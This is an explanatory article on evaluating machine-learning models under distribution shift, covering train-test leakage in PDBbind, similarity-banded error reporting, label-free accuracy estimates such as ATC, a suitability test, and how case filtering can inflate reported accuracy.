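The pK scale is logarithmic, so one unit is a factor of ten. If two ligands have a similarity of 0.6, the second condition is met when they are less than 0.8 ångströms apart. The team also removed training complexes with a nearly identical ligand and a similar binding strength, regardless of the protein.

About 49% of the test complexes had a close match in the training data. The filter removed 711 training complexes that closely matched test complexes and another 1,451 that nearly repeated other training complexes. Graber and colleagues call the filtered dataset PDBbind CleanSplit. The table shows root-mean-square errors on CASF2016, in pK units, for methods trained on each version of the data.

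| Method | Original PDBbind | CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Average of the five with the most similar ligands | 1.54 | 1.71 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS, the team's own network | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS without any information about the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |

On the original data, looking up similar complexes was competitive with some published neural networks. GEMS also did fairly well without any information about the protein, so it can't have been relying on how ligand and protein interact. After the team retrained Pafnucy on the original data, it had the lowest error of all published models, so a buyer who relied on that test would have chosen it over the others. But on CleanSplit, its typical error grew from a factor of 11 to a factor of 30, and it fell behind both GEMS and another network,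 GenScore, whose typical error was a factor of about 23.

The smaller training set is unlikely to explain these losses. On the 144 test complexes that never had a close match, the error of GEMS fell from 1.48 to 1.37 after filtering. Its error on the other 141, inferred from the overall figures, rose from about 0.88 to 1.24. The model could therefore answer about half of the original test largely from memory, while the other half was hard.

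CleanSplit also has a drawback, because its filter uses the test labels. Suppose a test complex has a pK of 7.0 and five similar training complexes have values of 6.8, 7.1, 7.3, 5.0 and 5.5. The filter removes the first three, so the average of the similar complexes falls from 6.3 to 5.25. Graber and colleagues keep similar complexes with different labels because they show how a small change in structure can alter binding. But this leaves a model that relies on memory with only the misleading examples, so part of its drop in performance may come from the labels of the remaining neighbours. GEMS also has an advantage in the comparison, because the team improved its design after seeing its benchmark result fall on CleanSplit.

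Other work supports the main finding. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, had already divided the database by similarity and assembled a separate test set from structures published since 2020. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that, on that division, the correlation between predicted and measured values fell by 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models. *KEPLA* (2025) tested two methods on three divisions, and the error of both rose as the overlap between training and test data fell.

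### Holding out whole groups

Developers can divide the data so that similar cases never appear in both the training set and the test set, instead of deleting near copies from an existing training set. BLOPIG's *Estimating the Generalisability of Machine Learning Models in Drug Discovery* recommends measuring the similarity of ligands, proteins and binding pockets, then grouping the data by single-linkage clustering. This method links any two cases whose similarity exceeds a cut-off and puts all connected cases in one cluster. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong together even if A and C have little in common. Each whole cluster then goes into one set or the other. With a low cut-off, chains of similar cases can join most of the data into a single cluster, which leaves little for the other set.

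Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, held out seven whole protein families for testing. These families were much less similar to the training data than CASF2016, which was still only moderately independent of that data after the CleanSplit filter. They also trained a generative model on the training complexes and used its likelihoods to check how different each test set was from them. The likelihoods agreed with the measured similarities for eight of the nine test sets and correlated with the errors of GEMS. The ninth set, which contained simple complexes, got a misleadingly high likelihood, much as images of house numbers did from a model trained on CIFAR-10. They corrected this by adding measurements of how the model transforms each complex into noise.

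The test set should be about as similar to the training data as the cases the model will be used on, so a strict division, which keeps similar examples out of the test set, is not always the right test. A company looking for drugs against a new protein family needs to know how well the model performs without similar training examples. A company that will only vary ligands for well-studied proteins will have such examples, so the strict test would underestimate how well the model performs for it. Either test should exclude near-copies of training examples that would not occur in use, such as a second photograph of a patient from the training set.

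### Errors by band of similarity

A developer who doesn't know how closely future cases will resemble the training data can report the error separately for different levels of similarity. For example, a company could test a classifier on 2,000 labelled cases, group them by their distance from the training data, and report the error for each group.

| Band | Test cases | Errors | Error rate | Share of test set | Share at a new site |
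|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1,400 | 56 | 4% | 70% | 30% |
| Middle | 450 | 54 | 12% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Far | 150 | 45 | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |
| All | 2,000 | 155 | 7.75% | 100% | 100% |

The average error of 7.75% mostly reflects the near band. The new site can score its own unlabelled cases to find its mix of bands, and then forecast its error:

forecast = 0.30 × 4% + 0.40 × 12% + 0.30 × 30% = 15%

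This forecast is less precise than the original test-set average, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points compared with 0.6, mainly because it depends heavily on only 150 far cases. The table gives no error rate for any cases at the new site that lie beyond the farthest test case.

The forecast reweights old errors, as in the earlier example of the two towns, giving each far case a weight of 0.30 / 0.075 = 4. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this importance weighting and notes that it assumes the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

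Suppose there are two possible labels, and the new site uses a different diagnostic rule that reverses the correct label for 10% of cases, regardless of whether the classifier was right. An error rate of e then becomes 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e). The rates in the three bands rise to 13.2%, 19.6% and 34%, and the site's true overall error rate is 22%. The forecast is still 15% because the inputs look the same as before.

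The forecast can also fail when every label is still correct, because cases in the same band may be unusual for different reasons. If the far test cases were badly lit photographs but the far cases at the new site show an unknown disease, the classifier will get all the disease cases wrong. The site's error would then be 1.2% + 4.8% + 30% = 36%. Labelling a small sample from the far band would quickly reveal this.

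Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a benchmark for models that predict how a ligand sits in a protein, divides its 2,073 test cases into eight bands by their similarity to the training data. The similarity score reflects both the ligand and the pocket it binds in. The least familiar band contains 76 cases and the most familiar 477. A model that succeeded on 90% of cases with a similarity above 40 and on 30% of the others would still average 80%, because only 331 cases have a similarity of 40 or below. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of four such models was linked to similarity with the training data to a comparable degree.

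Models can still perform well on cases that differ from their training data in one respect. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three models on one enzyme with ligands unlike those in their training data. The models placed 90–92% of the ligands in the right area, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program. Because the study used only one enzyme, the result applies to new ligands but not to new proteins. Bands based only on ligand similarity would have made these cases look riskier than they were.

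### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A site without labels can also use the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the model's error on labelled validation data from the original source.
2. Find the confidence threshold t for which the share of validation cases below t equals that error.
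3. Score the unlabelled new cases. The share below t is the estimated error.

Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 validation cases wrong, and 100 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.72. If 1,100 of 5,000 new cases fall below 0.72, the estimated error is 22%.

ATC's estimate can be right even if some answers below the threshold are correct, as long as equally many above it are wrong. In validation, perhaps 60 of the 100 cases below the threshold were wrong, along with 40 of the 900 above it. The 40 correct answers below the threshold then balance the 40 errors above it. If both error rates stayed the same at the new site, the true error would be 0.22 × 60% + 0.78 × 4.4% = 16.7%, and ATC's estimate of 22% would be too pessimistic. For that estimate to be right while the error rate below the threshold stays at 60%, the rate above it must rise from 4.4% to 11.3%. ATC therefore works best when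 a shift makes the model overconfident, which is common.

The results fit this explanation. The table shows how far, on average, three estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. All three use confidence that the team first adjusted on validation data. Reweighting assumes that the error rate at each level of confidence stays the same.

| New data | Average confidence | Reweighting by confidence | ATC |
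|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Objects, same subtypes as in training | 16.1 | 17.2 | 10.2 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 31.5 | 20.1 |

ATC gave the most accurate estimate in every row, but it was off by 20 points when familiar classes contained new subtypes, such as an unfamiliar kind of boat. An error that large makes the estimate of little use in deciding whether to buy a model.

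Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different accuracies. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in one town have influenza, and 160 of them have a fever. Of the 800 other patients, 160 also have a fever. A model that diagnoses influenza in everyone with a fever makes 160 false diagnoses and misses 40 cases, an error of 20%. In a second town, 500 of 1,000 patients have a fever, but the records don't show who has influenza, so they fit two explanations with different errors. If influenza is more common there, but fever is as frequent as before among patients with influenza and among those without it (label shift), 500 patients have influenza and the error is still 20%. If fever is more common, but patients with a fever and patients without one are each as likely to have influenza as before (covariate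 shift), the error is about 28%.

Newer methods are more accurate, but their accuracy still depends on the type of shift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) gives each predicted class its own threshold, because models trained on classes of unequal size tend to be overconfident about the common ones. This reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points across 197 shifts in three image tasks. A combination of several methods had an average error of 3.1 points, though the team chose a different combination for each task and performance measure. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the average error across methods was still 22 points with class-specific settings, compared with 27 without them.

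Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed their tool for changes in scanners and imaging settings. They advise users to confirm that the labelling rules and patient population have not changed, and to check a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe.

A small labelled sample can also replace an estimate made without labels. If the model's accuracy is 90%, about 47 randomly chosen labelled cases give an average error of 3.5 points, the same as the improved version of ATC. If its accuracy is 70%, it takes about 109 cases. The labelled estimate needs no assumption about the shift. Methods without labels are therefore most useful when labels arrive years later, or when a company has to monitor hundreds of sites.

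### A statistical test of suitability

A buyer may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this. The test calculates 12 quantities from the classifier's output for each case, including its largest softmax probability and its energy. It uses labelled data from the original source to fit a simple model that converts these quantities into the probability that the classifier is right. It then averages this probability separately over the original test data and the user's unlabelled data.

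The test starts from the assumption that the classifier is unsuitable:

H₀: average for user data < average for test data − m

Here m is the largest acceptable drop. The test returns "suitable" only if the data reject H₀, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the average is 0.90 on the test data and 0.89 on the user data, and m is 0.03. The user average is then 0.02 above the limit of 0.87. If the standard error is 0.01, that margin is two standard errors, which is enough to reject H₀ at the 5% level. If the standard error is 0.02, the result is inconclusive. A vendor therefore can't pass by supplying too little data, as it could with an ordinary test for a difference.

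On satellite images, with m set to zero, the test never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than three points, but it made some mistakes when the drop was smaller. The result comes from nearly 29,000 experiments, but these reuse 46 sets of user images and three trained classifiers, so they are much weaker evidence than 29,000 independent trials.

The guarantee on false approvals requires the estimated probabilities to match the real accuracy on the user's data. Pouget and colleagues suggest correcting the margin with a small labelled sample:

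corrected m = m + overestimate on test data − overestimate on user data

If the estimates are 1 point too high on the test data and 4 points too high on the user data, correcting for these errors reduces a margin of 3 points to zero (0.03 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0). The main experiments did not use this correction. The sample also adds uncertainty. With 100 labels and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 points, as large as the original margin. The test covers only covariate shift, and it relies on the user to supply representative data.

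### How filtering raises a result

All of these methods keep every test case, but a filter that removes cases can raise the reported result without changing any of the model's answers. When Schreyer and colleagues used SAGE to remove altered MNIST digits with scores below 0.05, the F1 of a separate classifier rose from 0.76 to 0.90. Such a gain means little without the coverage, which is the share of cases the filter keeps. For example, if a classifier is right on 7,600 of 10,000 images, two filters could both raise its accuracy to 90% while keeping very different numbers of images.

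| | Images kept | Right answers kept | Accuracy | Right answers discarded | Errors discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 7,600 | 76% | 0 | 0 |
| Filter A | 8,000 | 7,200 | 90% | 400 | 1,600 |
| Filter B | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 5,800 | 2,200 |

The model misclassifies four of every five images that filter A rejects, but correctly classifies almost three quarters of those that filter B rejects. Readers have to estimate the coverage for the SAGE result from a plot.

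Schreyer and colleagues also don't compare the filter with random removal. Removing images at random leaves the expected accuracy unchanged, so this comparison mainly shows how much of a gain could be chance. A stricter version removes, at random, as many images of each type of alteration as the filter did. SAGE gave inverted and very noisy digits the lowest scores, so the filter changed the mix of alterations. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of lightly stretched and inverted digits, and a classifier is right on 95% of the stretched ones and 40% of the inverted ones. Dropping all the inverted digits raises its accuracy from 67.5% to 95%. A filter that did this would not have identified any errors among the stretched digits, and a simple check for inverted images would do equally well.

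The paper also doesn't compare SAGE with the tested classifier's own confidence. SAGE includes a confidence score, but it comes from a different network. If the tested classifier's confidence reached an F1 of 0.90 while keeping more images, there would be little reason to build SAGE for this purpose.

Kazanskii and Kasianov provide more of this information for their distance filter. They plot accuracy at every level of coverage next to the unfiltered result, and tuned the filter on images they didn't use for testing.

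### What a buyer or regulator could miss

Suppose a company tests a skin-cancer classifier on 1,000 lesions, 100 of them malignant. A similarity filter sets aside 300 lesions as unsuitable.

| | All lesions | Accepted | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Malignant and detected | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Benign | 900 | 650 | 250 |
| Benign and cleared | 810 | 617 | 193 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 95% | 75% |
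| Share of cancers detected | 80% | 96% | 64% |

An advertisement could correctly state that the product detects 96% of cancers in suitable photographs, even though half of the cancers were in photographs that the filter set aside. If nobody examines those patients, the product finds only 48 of 100 cancers, fewer than the classifier would find without the filter. If a dermatologist who detects 90% of cancers examines those patients, the system finds 48 + 45 = 93, but the hospital has to pay for 300 examinations.

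A competing classifier that detects 85% of cancers in all 1,000 photographs is better than this one, which detects 80% of them, but its advertised figure would look worse. It could probably raise that figure by rejecting hard cases too. The filter may also reject more photographs at another hospital. If coverage there falls from 70% to 40%, accuracy on accepted cases may stay at 95% while the dermatologists' workload doubles.

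Cases can also drop out of a test without deliberate filtering, when a model fails to produce an answer. The main comparison in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* covers only cases for which all four models gave a prediction. This compares the models' predictions fairly, but it leaves out how often each model fails. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, which evaluates entries in a prediction contest, instead scores every missing prediction as zero. That is closer to the experience of a user who has no other method to use.

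### What an honest report must state

A report on a filtered test should give a buyer or regulator the following information:

1. **The unfiltered result**, next to the filtered one and with the same performance measure.
2. **Coverage**, as a number of cases and a percentage, for each class, patient group and site. An overall coverage of 70% can hide a coverage of 20% for a rare disease.
3. **The rejected cases**, including the model's accuracy on them, who handles them in use, and the performance and workload of the whole system.
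4. **The threshold**, and the data the developers used to choose it. They should fix it before they see the test labels and show results at other thresholds as well.
5. **Comparisons at equal coverage**, with random removal and with the model's own confidence.
6. **Every other exclusion**, such as damaged files, ambiguous labels and missing outputs, with the number of cases and the reason.
7. **Similarity to the training data**, including how the developers searched for near copies, how many they found, and the error and number of cases in each band.
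8. **Estimates made without labels**, which the report should keep separate from measured results. It should name the type of shift they assume and give the size and result of any labelled check.
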